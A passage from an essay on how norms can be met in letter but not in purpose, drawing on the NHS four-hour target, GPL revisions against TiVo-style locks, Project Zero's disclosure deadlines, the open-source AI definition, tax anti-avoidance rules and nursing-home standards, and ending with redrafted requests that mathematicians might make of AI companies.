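Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, seem to have saved lives. Sicker patients had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but mortality fell by about as much. The biggest benefits were for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where delay is dangerous, and there was no benefit for several cancers. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons don't prove causation, though all of the comparisons support the same conclusion.

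The target worked when most hospitals were close to meeting it. England last met the 95% standard for a full year in 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). In 2025–26 the figure was 74.9%. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the target gives the hospital no further reason to hurry. About 10% of patients now wait at least twelve hours, up from around 3% before the pandemic. These patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, though some of that difference may be because they were sicker.

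Newer versions of the target also have weaknesses. The interim targets for 2024 to 2026 applied only to March, although performance is usually worse in winter. The national figure combines major emergency departments, which met the limit for 60.9% of visits, with minor injury units, which met it for about 96%. Treating more sprained ankles in minor injury units would therefore raise the national figure without shortening anyone's wait in a major department. In 2025 the health service also set a limit of 10% on twelve-hour waits and met it, but that limit was about three times the share before the pandemic.

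### How close the proxy is to the goal

Waiting can itself harm someone with sepsis, so a hospital that moves the patient sooner does some good even if its manager only wants to avoid a fine. The placeholder admissions were wasteful, but they didn't cancel this benefit, because the patients did leave the emergency department earlier.

A trial registry entry or a ticked box on a surgical checklist cannot help a patient directly. An editor has to compare the entry with the paper, and the surgical team has to listen to what its members say. People can complete the entry or tick the box without anyone taking these further steps, and the records will look the same as if they had.

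The heart drugs show that experts can misjudge how close a proxy is to the goal. Extra beats seemed to lead directly to sudden death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. The investigators found the problem because they counted deaths and compared them with those in a placebo group. An audit of how well doctors suppressed the beats would have missed it.

Checking a proxy against its goal can also show that a proxy that looks bad is worth keeping. In early 2020 the health secretary suggested that the government might scrap the four-hour target. The mortality figures were a good reason to keep it, despite the rush of departures before the limit and the pointless admissions.

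Mathematicians have nothing like a record of deaths, so they might take much longer to find out if a norm about AI-generated proofs failed to produce understanding.

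## What does software show?

Programmers publish many of their norms in numbered or dated versions and debate each change in public. Outsiders can therefore see what a rule first required, how someone got around it, and what happened after the rule changed.

### The GNU General Public License

Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) to protect software users. *RMS announces release of GPLv3* (Stallman, 2007) lists the freedoms it is meant to secure: to run a program as one wishes, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on changed copies. Changing a program requires its *source code*, the text that programmers write, because people can hardly read the version a computer runs. Anyone who distributes a GPL program must therefore offer the source code too, under the same licence.

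Access to source code was a good proxy for the freedom to change a program as long as anyone who had the code could run an altered version. TiVo gave customers the source code of the GPL software in its digital video recorders, but according to Stallman, the recorders checked the software's digital signature and shut down if anyone had modified it. He said that TiVo and others like it "comply formally" with version 2 of the GPL, which dates from 1991, while the user gets no benefit.

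FSFLA's *GPLv3 Tivo and Linux* (2007) sets out the argument in TiVo's defence. Version 2 of the GPL forbids distributors to restrict people's rights to copy, distribute or modify a program. TiVo restricted only the running of modified copies, and the licence doesn't grant a right to run them.

Kühn (2021), who led the FSF's enforcement against TiVo, remembers the case differently in *“Tivoization” & Your Right to Install Under Copyleft & GPL*. He says he contacted TiVo in June 2002 because some customers could not get the source code it had offered them. He and a colleague then found that the installation scripts, which version 2 explicitly requires, were incomplete. TiVo supplied complete scripts, and customers could install their own versions of Linux. In a model released in 2006, however, TiVo's own television application stopped working if a customer did this. The customer still had a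 working computer with video equipment attached, and could turn it into a recorder again with other free software.

On either account, users could not fix one annoyance and keep using TiVo's service. Kühn isn't much bothered by this, because a broken application gives people a reason to install a free one.

Whether TiVo defeated the licence's purpose also depends on whose purpose counts. Stallman often tells how he wanted to fix the software of a printer at MIT but couldn't get the source code. As Kühn points out, he wanted to fix that printer, not build another one. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system TiVo used), chose the same licence for a different reason. *An Ode to GPLv2* (Torvalds, 2006) describes it as "tit-for-tat", meaning that people may use the software however they like if they give their improvements back. TiVo published its changes,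 so it met Torvalds's purpose.

### Closing the gap, and the price

The FSF published version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) in June 2007 after four drafts. Anyone who sells a consumer product containing software under this version must give buyers whatever they need to install modified versions of that software. ManualsLib's reprint of the *GNU General Public License (GPL3)* includes "authorization keys" in this requirement, meaning the secret codes that make a device accept software. GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains that a company must disclose a key only if buyers need it to modify GPL software on their device. GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* adds that the requirement exempts products made almost exclusively for businesses, as well as devices whose software nobody can replace, including the manufacturer. A company could therefore comply by giving up its own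 ability to update a product, though few would want to.

Version 3 also closed a gap used by Microsoft and Novell, whose conduct looks more like deliberate creative compliance than TiVo's. Version 2 restricted patent deals only where the distributor itself received a patent licence. Microsoft's deal with Novell, which distributed Linux, promised Novell's customers protection from patent claims but gave Novell no licence. In response, Stallman's drafters wrote version 3 so that once Microsoft distributed programs under it, that protection would extend to everyone who used them.

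The clause aimed at TiVo is also ambiguous. The information supplied must ensure that nothing interferes with the "continued functioning of the modified object code" merely because someone modified it. In 2012, Kühn asked Stallman whether this meant a company's separate, proprietary programs must also keep working. Stallman replied, "Absolutely. And I wrote it specifically to do that!" But the clause mentions only the modified code, and the Software Freedom Conservancy, the nonprofit where Kühn works, said in 2025 that version 3 sometimes lets a manufacturer's proprietary software stop working. The clause's supporters therefore disagree about whether it covers what TiVo did.

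Rewriting a norm may also make the old version harder to enforce. In 2021 the Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio over the GPL software in its sets. Vizio asked the court to rule that version 2 did not require it to help people reinstall modified software in a way that keeps the television working properly. It argued, among other things, that the explicit reinstallation requirement in version 3 suggests that version 2 has none. Kühn had already objected to this kind of reasoning because a requirement added to a later document can't change what an earlier one meant. That is true, but a defendant can still use the later document as evidence of what the drafters could have written.

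In December 2025 the Orange County Superior Court judge sided with Vizio in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025). The judge reasoned similarly, though without relying on the comparison with version 3, that the drafters could easily have included such a duty and that the absence of the words is "dispositive". The licence's preamble promises that people can change the software, which the judge took to mean that they can obtain the code, revise it and use it in other programs.

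In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the Conservancy responded that it had never asked for the televisions to keep working properly. It wants owners to be able to install free software even if Vizio's own application then fails. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, is only partly persuaded. The Conservancy's complaint describes developers removing surveillance features and keeping old televisions useful, and nobody can do either with source code they cannot install. He doubts that the more modest claim would have fared better. The judge had earlier tentatively ruled that Vizio did owe the source code itself, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). A jury trial on that question is scheduled to start on 10 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source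 trial*.

Version 3 helps only where programmers adopt it. InternetNews' *Torvalds Still Keen On GPLv2* gives an early count of more than 1,400 projects that had moved to it, but the Linux kernel was not among them. Many GPL programs carry a notice allowing people to use them under "any later version" of the licence. The kernel has no such notice, as Barr reports in *Linus says no to GPLv3*. To change its licence, the developers would have needed permission from a vast number of contributors, some of whom had died.

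Ten kernel maintainers rejected the second draft of GPLv3 in *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues, 2006). They disliked what TiVo-style locks did to users, but they thought a licence should never restrict what people do with the software. They also objected that every attempt to write a clause against the locks had ruled out "innocent and beneficial uses of encryption". They feared that companies would withdraw over the patent terms, and that programs would split into two groups that nobody could legally combine. The FSF later narrowed the clause to consumer products, which partly answered the objection about drafting. The split they feared did occur, because code available only under version 2 cannot go into the same program as code under version 3.

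Corbet thinks that if the kernel had moved to version 3, much of the industry built around it might have left, and writes that "a kernel that is not used provides no freedom at all". We can't test this, but some companies did avoid version 3 in other software. Bash is a widely used command-line program, and Apple kept shipping the last release licensed under version 2 long after newer ones had appeared. In 2019 it made a different program the default on Macs.

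The new clause removes most of the argument where it applies, but manufacturers can still build a locked device from the kernel and other programs that the clause doesn't cover. Corbet describes such locks as increasingly common. Torvalds (2025), in *GPLv2 affirmation*, welcomed the Vizio ruling and repeated that the kernel's licence covers software, not the hardware it runs on.

### Software that nobody distributes

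The GPL's duties begin when somebody distributes a program. A company that changes a GPL program and runs it on its own servers gives nobody a copy, so it can serve millions of people without sharing its changes. Robots.txt has a similar gap, since it covers a crawler's visit but not how anyone later uses what the crawler collected.

The FSF published the Affero GPL version 3 in November 2007 to address this, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Affero General Public License V3 Released* (2007) reports. Its main addition to the ordinary GPL version 3 is that anyone who modifies the program and lets people use it over a network must let them download the modified source code. The preamble, reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3*, states that the purpose is to make the changes available to the community.

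The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* acknowledges a limit of this clause. People who do their computing on someone else's server have no control over that computing, even if they have the source code on their own laptops, and they don't know what else the server is running. The FSF could not think of any licence condition that would fix this, and advises people to refuse such services. The clause therefore helps developers who want to see each other's improvements, but does much less for the users whose freedom Stallman set out to protect.

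The clause also discourages adoption. Google, for one, forbids its staff to use Affero code. Another gap remained because the duty applies only to modified programs, so a cloud company could sell access to an unmodified one without having to publish any code. MongoDB, whose database was under the Affero licence, objected to cloud companies profiting in this way. In 2018 it switched to a licence that requires anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code of the entire service. The Open Source Initiative, which decides which licences count as open source, doesn't accept the new licence.

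Another part of the Affero licence is meant to cover a whole kind of evasion rather than a single case. If somebody adds a further restriction to the licence, anyone who receives the program may remove that restriction. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) applies this to programs that people may share only with advertising they can't remove. Users can therefore remove a restriction that nobody had thought of when the licence was written in 2007, without waiting for a new version, though they may still have to defend the removal in court.

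### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Google's Project Zero is a team that looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software. For over a decade before the team began in 2014, Google's researchers reported flaws to vendors and let the vendors decide when to make them public. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the technical details whether or not a fix exists. Vendors responded, and by 2019 they were fixing 97.7% of the flaws within the deadline (Willis, 2020).

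Releasing a fix, or patch, is still only a proxy for safety. Willis wrote that users typically become safer only once they install it. He also complained that vendors were "papering over the cracks", blocking the reported attack without repairing the underlying fault, so that attackers could revive the attack with small changes. He worried that pressure for speed made this worse. The same problem arises when a builder is offered a bonus for finishing early and stops taking care.

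| Year | When Project Zero publishes the details | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | After 90 days or when a fix appears, whichever comes first | Faster patches |
| 2020 trial | After 90 days, even if a fix appears earlier | Faster patches, thorough patches and quicker installation |
| 2021 trial | 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline; otherwise at 90 days | The same three aims |
| 2025 trial | As in 2021, with a public notice within a week that a report exists | Better coordination among everyone who has to ship a fix |

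Before 2020, a vendor that fixed a flaw quickly could cause attackers to read about it sooner. The 2020 rule reversed this incentive. If a vendor issued a patch on day 20, its customers had 70 days to install it before the flaw was made public. The team also began adding incomplete fixes to the original report without setting a new deadline, so vendors could no longer gain time by issuing them.

The theory was sensible, but Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how quickly vendors developed patches. Vendors also still complained that details came out before most users had updated. He concluded that they hadn't clearly understood that the 90 days included time for users to install the patch, and gave them a separate 30 days for that. He admitted that this would make it harder for people defending networks to assess their risks and test the patches. Willis hoped to shorten the periods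 to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but in July 2025 they were still 90 and 30.

The 2025 change addresses an earlier delay, which can arise when the developer of a component fixes a flaw promptly but a phone maker that uses the component takes months to pass the fix on. An early notice lets the phone maker know to expect a fix, without describing the flaw. Project Zero argues that attackers learn little from knowing only that a complicated program has a bug.

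The team's published fix rate includes fixes made after the original 90-day limit. By 29 July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws under deadline, but since February 2015 the team has allowed 14 extra days to vendors who promise a fix within them. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the extra 14 days, leaving 60 without a patch. The headline rate for this period is 96.9%, but vendors fixed only 84.5% of the flaws within the original limit.

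None of these figures measures installations. If a vendor issues a patch on day 89 and half its customers don't install it for a year, the case still counts as a success. The 30 days give people time to update, but the policy doesn't require anyone to check whether they have. Vendors of self-updating products often know how many devices have the new version, so Project Zero could ask them to publish that number when the 30 days end. This would bring the measurement closer to the goal than any of the three revisions did.

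The deadline has still changed vendors' behaviour. One responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These examples come from Project Zero itself, which also reports that some vendors now prioritise the flaws it reports over those reported without a deadline. Unlike AGMAI, Project Zero can publish information that the vendor wants to keep private. It publishes on a fixed date, and Google has granted exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

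### What counts as "open source" AI

The Open Source Initiative has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. It tried to register "open source" as a trademark but failed because the term was too descriptive, so it has mostly had to rely on persuasion. Courts occasionally help, as in 2022, when a US appeals court upheld an order against a company that had advertised a version of the Neo4j database as free and open source when its licence carried an extra restriction.

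AI models made the term much harder to protect from misuse. A language model consists mainly of *weights*, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on text. A developer can let everyone download the weights, so that people can run the model and adapt it with further training, but keep the original text and the training code secret.

In October 2024 the Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, but need only describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover all the data, including any the developer can't share, and say where people can get the parts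 that are public or for sale.

The Initiative had practical reasons for this compromise. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them, and copyright law in some countries lets developers train on texts they can't redistribute. If the definition had required developers to release every training document, few useful systems could have qualified. The Initiative found that several systems met its terms, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

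Kühn and others in the free-software movement objected that the Initiative had given up the freedom to study a system to make the label attainable. A researcher who suspects that a model learned a prejudice from its training text, or that the text contained the answers to a test, needs the text itself to check. The FSF took a stricter line that same month, saying that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data are free too, but that using a non-free application trained on, say, medical records might be ethically excusable. The FSF's approach seems the better way to handle the hospital's problem, because a system can be worth using without qualifying for the label.

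Others thought the definition required too much. The software company Red Hat argued in 2025 that openly licensed weights, together with open-source software around them, were enough. Most people who modify a model start from its weights, since training a large one again could cost millions of dollars. In that sense the weights are closer than the data to what version 2 of the GPL calls the "preferred form of the work for making modifications". This repeats the disagreement between Stallman and Torvalds. The weights let people do a great deal to build on a model, but not much to inspect or reproduce it.

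The test of a "substantially equivalent system" is also hard to apply. It describes a goal instead of a file to check, and nobody is likely to spend millions on retraining a model to find out whether its documentation was adequate. The required list of sources helps, but web pages change or disappear, so even an honest list may soon be useless for rebuilding the data.

Developers have used the term "open source" much more loosely. Meta applied it to its Llama models, although their licence prohibited some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission. When the Initiative objected, Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI. DeepSeek also called its R1 model open source when it released it in January 2025. The licence had almost no restrictions, but DeepSeek kept the training data private. OpenAI was more careful that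 August, describing its gpt-oss models as "open-weight", although "oss" usually stands for "open-source software".

Some developers have shown that much fuller disclosure is possible. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus and the Allen Institute released Olmo 3, both with training code and the means to obtain or reconstruct the training data. Neither was among the strongest models of its time, so a company might reply that such openness makes models weaker. But both were real alternatives for researchers who needed to see the data.

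The term "open source" now has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of their duties to document them, unless a model poses systemic risks. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined from August 2026. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, so a licence like Llama's would fail. But a company that drops those restrictions can claim the exemption while publishing only a summary of its training data.

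## How can a norm be written so that its goal binds?

The Open Source Initiative's test for AI models states a goal, but hardly anyone could afford to apply it properly. For a goal to bind, drafters also have to settle how to tell whether a company has reached it, who decides, and what happens if it hasn't. Lawyers and regulators have several tools for this, but most rely on a court or a regulator and need some adapting to suit a voluntary request to an AI company.

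### Purpose clauses

A purpose clause states a norm's goal and how people should read the rest. Many documents only state the goal. England's Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil lawsuits, begin with an "overriding objective" of dealing with cases justly and at proportionate cost, and then instruct judges to give effect to it whenever they interpret any other rule. The preamble to version 2 of the GPL has no such instruction, and the judge in the Vizio case narrowly read its promise about changing software.

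Even a well-made purpose clause works only where the rest of the wording leaves some doubt. In *Vinos v Marks & Spencer* (2000), an injured employee's lawyers delivered the claim nine days late and argued that barring it for such a small slip was unjust. The Court of Appeal held that the overriding objective didn't let judges ignore a rule whose meaning was plain.

AGMAI could therefore use a purpose clause to explain what "proprietary" means in its request to stop testing. If the goal is to give other mathematicians access, a model that anyone can pay to use is acceptable. But a purpose clause would not turn a request for a Lean file into a request for a proof that people understand.

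A company could also exploit the clause. Suppose it dislikes publishing its prompts and announces that a friendly AI-written summary serves human understanding better. With no judge to disagree, it could use the purpose clause as an excuse to ignore a clear request. A safer clause would let the purpose add to a company's duties but never remove any. That would be unfair to the occasional company that, like Fuller's sleeping passenger, breaks a norm's wording without doing harm, so such a company needs another way to make its case.

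### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

A rule fixes in advance what people must do, whereas a standard states an aim and leaves somebody to apply it later. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between them mainly as a question of when to give the law its content. The drafters of a rule do this before anyone acts. Under a standard, people must predict what a judge will decide, and the judge works it out afterwards. Settling the answer once takes less work if the same situation arises often, but if it arises rarely and in varied forms, drafters who try to settle everything beforehand will waste effort on cases that never happen.

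Suppose a rule takes R hours to write and r hours to apply each time, while a standard takes S hours to write and s hours to apply. The rule is cheaper when the number of cases exceeds

(R − S) / (s − r).

In an invented example, a rule takes 100 hours to write and half an hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 3 hours to apply. The rule takes less total time once there are more than 36 cases. OpenAI released 722 papers in October. Writing the rule and checking all of them against it would take 461 hours, compared with 2,176 for the standard. But if a committee has to decide only five times whether a company's funding is adequate, the standard takes 25 hours and the rule more than 100.

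Kaplow separates whether a norm is a rule or a standard from how detailed it is, since a rule can have dozens of exceptions and a standard can direct a judge to a single consideration. People who complain that rules are over-inclusive are often comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, when a more detailed rule might have fixed the problem. Precedents also blur the difference between rules and standards, because after a few decisions people can look up how judges applied the standard.

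A standard like "the best they can," used in requests such as AGMAI's, gives a company a reason to understate the ability of its unreleased model. The company would have no such reason under a rule that every paper must define its terms and cite its sources.

Drafters seldom have to choose between goals and rules. A UK government report on goals-based regulation found that regulators rarely use either in pure form. They attach guidelines to goals and exceptions to rules. The report also found little empirical work comparing the two approaches.

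### Anti-avoidance tests in tax law

Tax authorities often deal with people who obey the words of a norm but defeat its purpose. The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of a scheme that complies with every specific provision.

1. Is it reasonable to conclude that gaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement?
2. If so, is the arrangement one that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action"? The court considers the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

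The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers. A court that thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if a reasonable person could disagree. The tax authority has to prove its case, and it must first seek an independent panel's opinion, which the court has to take into account. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme for rewarding staff in gold. Parliament hadn't needed to add gold to a list, whereas the government of McBarnet's day might have added fine wine to one.

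Many tax treaties now contain a stricter version, the *principal purpose test*. Suppose a company sends its dividends through a letterbox company in another country because that country's treaty offers a lower tax rate. The tax authority can refuse the lower rate if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement. The company then keeps the rate only if it can show that granting the rate accords with the treaty's object and purpose. Under the British rule, by contrast, the authority has to show that the scheme was abusive.

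AGMAI could borrow either approach. It might write that a company has not met a request if the company evidently arranged its work to satisfy the wording without serving the goal. This would address creative compliance, but not a sincere company whose Lean files help nobody or an open refusal like OpenAI's.

### Burdens, judges, explanations and dates

A norm can require those it binds to show that they have met its goal. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and insurers until 2013, did this with its principle that firms must treat their customers fairly. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes how the regulator set six outcomes and made firms produce evidence of achieving them at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints. Firms also had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff.

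Firms then offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold people suitable products. The FSA rejected the surveys because a customer who can't judge a complicated investment may be happy with the wrong one. Putting the burden of proof on a company thus invites it to choose its own proxy. An AI company asked to show that people understand its proofs would probably start with download figures or a survey showing that readers enjoyed the summaries. A norm should rule out such evidence in advance.

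The norm should also name somebody to weigh whatever evidence remains. A separate panel would be better than AGMAI, although AGMAI is an obvious candidate. Hairer writes that its members have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. But AGMAI describes itself as an adviser and a possible channel of communication between mathematicians and the industry. If it also passed judgement, companies might consult it less frankly, and it would sometimes be assessing conduct that it had privately recommended.

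*Comply or explain* lets a company justify breaking a norm when the breach is harmless. British listed companies have worked under such a system since the 1990s. A company either follows each provision of the corporate governance code or publishes its reasons for departing from it, and shareholders decide whether the reasons are good enough. The system depends on somebody reading these reasons. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 large British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose, but companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A company that explains a departure can also say that it has complied with the system, which is the kind of statement AGMAI needs to prevent.

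Finally, a review date lets drafters correct a norm when circumstances change. This matters when formalising a famous proof can become several times faster within two months. But whoever is in charge on the date may renew the norm without much thought. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and then made 14 of them permanent. The drafters therefore have to say what happens if nobody acts. If the norm lapses by default, keeping it requires a new decision, but a company that wants it gone can benefit by delaying that decision.

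### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

The best field evidence that broad goals can work comes from nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 standards for inspecting them, which it had negotiated with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One called for a homelike environment, and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, admit that they agreed at the time and were embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators. Most American inspectors were checking more than a thousand federal and state regulations.

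The researchers then tested whether different inspectors would reach the same verdict. In about 50 Australian homes, an experienced nurse inspected the home alongside the official team without discussing the standards with it. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88% of homes, and their total scores had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

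American inspectors agreed much less. In Tennessee, two teams visited each of 21 homes a day apart, and the second cited only 25% of the regulations that the first had cited. When federal inspectors followed state inspectors into 20 homes in a Wisconsin project, the two groups agreed on just 8% of the 437 deficiencies. In a study in New York and Massachusetts, agreement was higher, at 58%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the American ones count only problems that inspectors cited, while the Australian ones also count agreement that a home had no problem. But Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that the Australian inspectors agreed as readily about failures as about passes, and that on 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed. Easy passes therefore can't account for most of the agreement.

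Legislators added detail to the regulations to limit inspectors' discretion, but ended up increasing it, because nobody can keep a thousand regulations in mind. One American inspector said that colleagues used about 10% of their state's regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others. Inspectors tended to form a general opinion of a home and then look for a regulation to cite. How hard they looked depended partly on how much effort they thought the managers were making.

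Managers also learned from the detail what to aim at. One administrator told the researchers, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." Where inspectors counted attendance at activities, for example, staff had a reason to wheel in residents who were asleep.

Australian inspection teams had few enough standards to discuss every one. They listed the good and bad evidence for each and had to justify their ratings to the home's managers. When a word was vague, they asked the residents what it meant to them. Inspectors can usually agree on whether the residents like their food, even if they may never agree on what counts as nice food.

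Inspectors can agree with each other and still be wrong. American inspectors who watched nurses give out medicines often found errors in 10% or more of cases, a problem the Australian visits missed. The Australian study also compared inspectors only within the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspect that inspectors from different states disagreed. The wording also did not work by itself, since 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. The researchers concede that their conclusion may be false, because the samples were small and the designs flawed on both sides. Harkins argues that decades of later studies have also found American inspections unreliable, which strengthens the case against the American system but is little evidence about the Australian one.

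The Australian method would transfer fairly naturally to mathematics. Nobody has a precise definition of understanding a proof, but a panel could ask people who have tried to learn a particular proof, including students, whether they can now explain and use it.

### Finance officers and vague standards

Accounting researchers have run experiments on the same question. American rules on leases used to contain numerical thresholds. For example, a company had to record a lease as debt if it covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could sign a lease for 74%.

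Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked chief financial officers to classify a lease under either a precise standard or a less precise one. Those using the less precise standard were less likely to choose the treatment that made the company look better, and they agreed with each other more. A strong audit committee restrained officers using the precise standard but had no effect on the others.

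There are two reasons to be careful with this result. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a follow-up experiment, notes that earlier studies had given participants only short-term incentives. It found that concern for a transaction's economic substance influenced participants' decisions under short-term incentives but not under long-term ones. Participants in every group also cut about $1 million from research spending to reach an earnings target, so changing the lease standard did not stop them from improving the figures in a way it didn't cover.

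*The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* predicts that vague rules can make reporting worse, because people with money at stake will persuade themselves that the convenient reading is right. This seems a real danger for AI companies, because nobody audits their claims to have given mathematicians "significant support", whereas a finance officer who stretches a vague standard has to face an auditor and perhaps later a court.

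### Who gains from a broad standard

The main objection to broad standards is that people can't tell what the standards require until somebody with power decides. Black (2008) gives an example from the London Stock Exchange's junior market. Its rules didn't specify what proportion of a company's shares the public must be able to buy, but the exchange expected at least 10%. Regular advisers knew this, though a newcomer couldn't have learned it from the rules. In another case, firms had for years sold pensions to people they didn't suit, and no regulator had taken action. When a British regulator ordered the firms to review those sales, they complained that it was changing the rules retrospectively.

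Uncertainty may also remove the flexibility a standard is supposed to offer. Schwarcz (2009) argues in *The 'Principles' Paradox* that a firm facing unpredictable liability will adopt the most cautious interpretation. It then behaves as if it were under a rule that nobody intended to write.

The people who decide what a standard means can gain a lot of influence. Black reports that consultants made good money from the fair-treatment principle by selling broadly similar compliance systems to different firms. Consumers, whom the principle protected, rarely took part in the discussions about what fairness meant. Similarly, in Edelman's account, courts came to treat the grievance procedures of personnel managers as evidence of fair treatment.

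Black's best reply is a 2004 case in which five traders at Citigroup used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion of them at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody had imagined them. The FSA relied on two general principles, about care and about proper risk management, to fine the bank £4 million and take away its profit of nearly £10 million.

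The FSA also partly reduced uncertainty for firms. A firm that followed approved industry guidance could use it as a defence, but the FSA did not treat a departure from the guidance as a breach. Firms could therefore follow the guidance for protection or find a better way of reaching the goal. The drawback is that cautious firms then have a new set of words to satisfy.

The financial crisis badly damaged this approach's reputation. Hector Sants, who ran the FSA, concluded that it "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black thinks the crisis was a poor test, because the regulator had supervised retail sales closely but left the large banks mostly to manage their own risks. That is a fair defence of the principles, but it also shows that they need close supervision. The FSA was under political pressure not to drive banking business away from London, and no wording could have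 protected it from that.

Black also explains why precise rules work better for an unwilling firm. A reluctant manager will argue with an inspector who says a building needs a safe system of work, but will find it much harder to argue about the required size of a fire door. Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company is willing to comply, so a norm for such companies should set a precise minimum and also let a judge ask whether the company has served the norm's goal.

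### Three AGMAI requests, redrafted

The redrafts below are the author's own example, and AGMAI has neither proposed nor endorsed them. They cover AGMAI's requests to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, to formalise proofs, and to support human understanding. The International Mathematical Union would appoint a panel of five mathematicians to apply them. At least two would be doctoral students or postdocs, and none could have taken an AI company's money in the previous three years.

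| | Clause 1: Stop testing | Clause 2: Formalise | Clause 3: Support understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Outside mathematicians can use any model that the company sets on open problems | Anyone can rely on a theorem without trusting the company | People outside the company can explain why the result is true and use its ideas |
| Observable sign | Outsiders have access before the company runs the model on an open problem | A Lean proof passes two independent checkers, and a specialist confirms that it proves the right statement | Two outside mathematicians explain the proof in public and answer questions |
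| Who judges | The panel, using an auditor who inspects the company's records | The checkers, and a specialist whom the panel chooses | The panel, after hearing from people who tried to learn the proof |
| By when | From 1 January 2027, with an audit every six months | 90 days after release | Two years after release |
| If the company misses it | The panel publicly records a refusal | The panel lists the result as unverified, and the company stops counting it as solved | The company pays for another year of work, up to five years in total |

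Clause 2 is mostly a rule because it has to deal with hundreds of papers. Clause 3 is closer to a standard, and the panel would apply it only to results it considers worth studying. For each of these, the company would pay for a year of one researcher's time before the release, and an existing nonprofit would choose the researcher, as AGMAI wanted. If the panel picked 40 of OpenAI's 372 results and a year cost $100,000, OpenAI would pay $4 million. Covering all 372 would cost $37.2 million.

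The penalty in clause 3 is only more funding, because AGMAI doesn't want companies to manage how people come to understand their results. A company can reasonably keep paying until the work is done or the five years end.

A company looking for the cheapest way to satisfy clause 1 would give access to a dozen mathematicians whom it already pays as consultants. They work outside the company, so the sign is present. It could also describe its attempts at open problems as training, and say that it wasn't testing anything. The repair is to add:

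> Any research mathematician may apply for access through an organisation that the company does not control. Those admitted use the same version of the model as the company's staff, with as much computing per problem, and may publish what they find. Running a model on a problem includes running it during training.

This need not be prohibitively expensive. If each attempt costs $100 to $1,000, the rough estimate for each of OpenAI's October results, ten attempts each for 1,000 mathematicians would cost $1 million to $10 million. The company could still hide some runs from the auditor, but it has to show that its records are complete, and the panel records any refusal to allow an inspection.

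Clause 2 has a neater loophole. Like AGMAI's original text, it has to allow gaps for standard theorems, so a company could take the hardest step of its own argument, label it a standard result and formalise everything else. It could also announce a theorem on its website in January but release the proof in June, so that the 90 days wouldn't start until then. The repaired clause reads:

> A formal proof may assume only results that appeared in a peer-reviewed publication before the company first publicly claimed the theorem. The company lists these results on the first page. The 90 days run from that first claim. The company does not present a formal proof as evidence that people understand the argument.

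Seventeen million lines of Lean would still satisfy clause 2. That is acceptable because the clause is meant to secure correctness, and its last sentence bars the company from using it to claim anything more.

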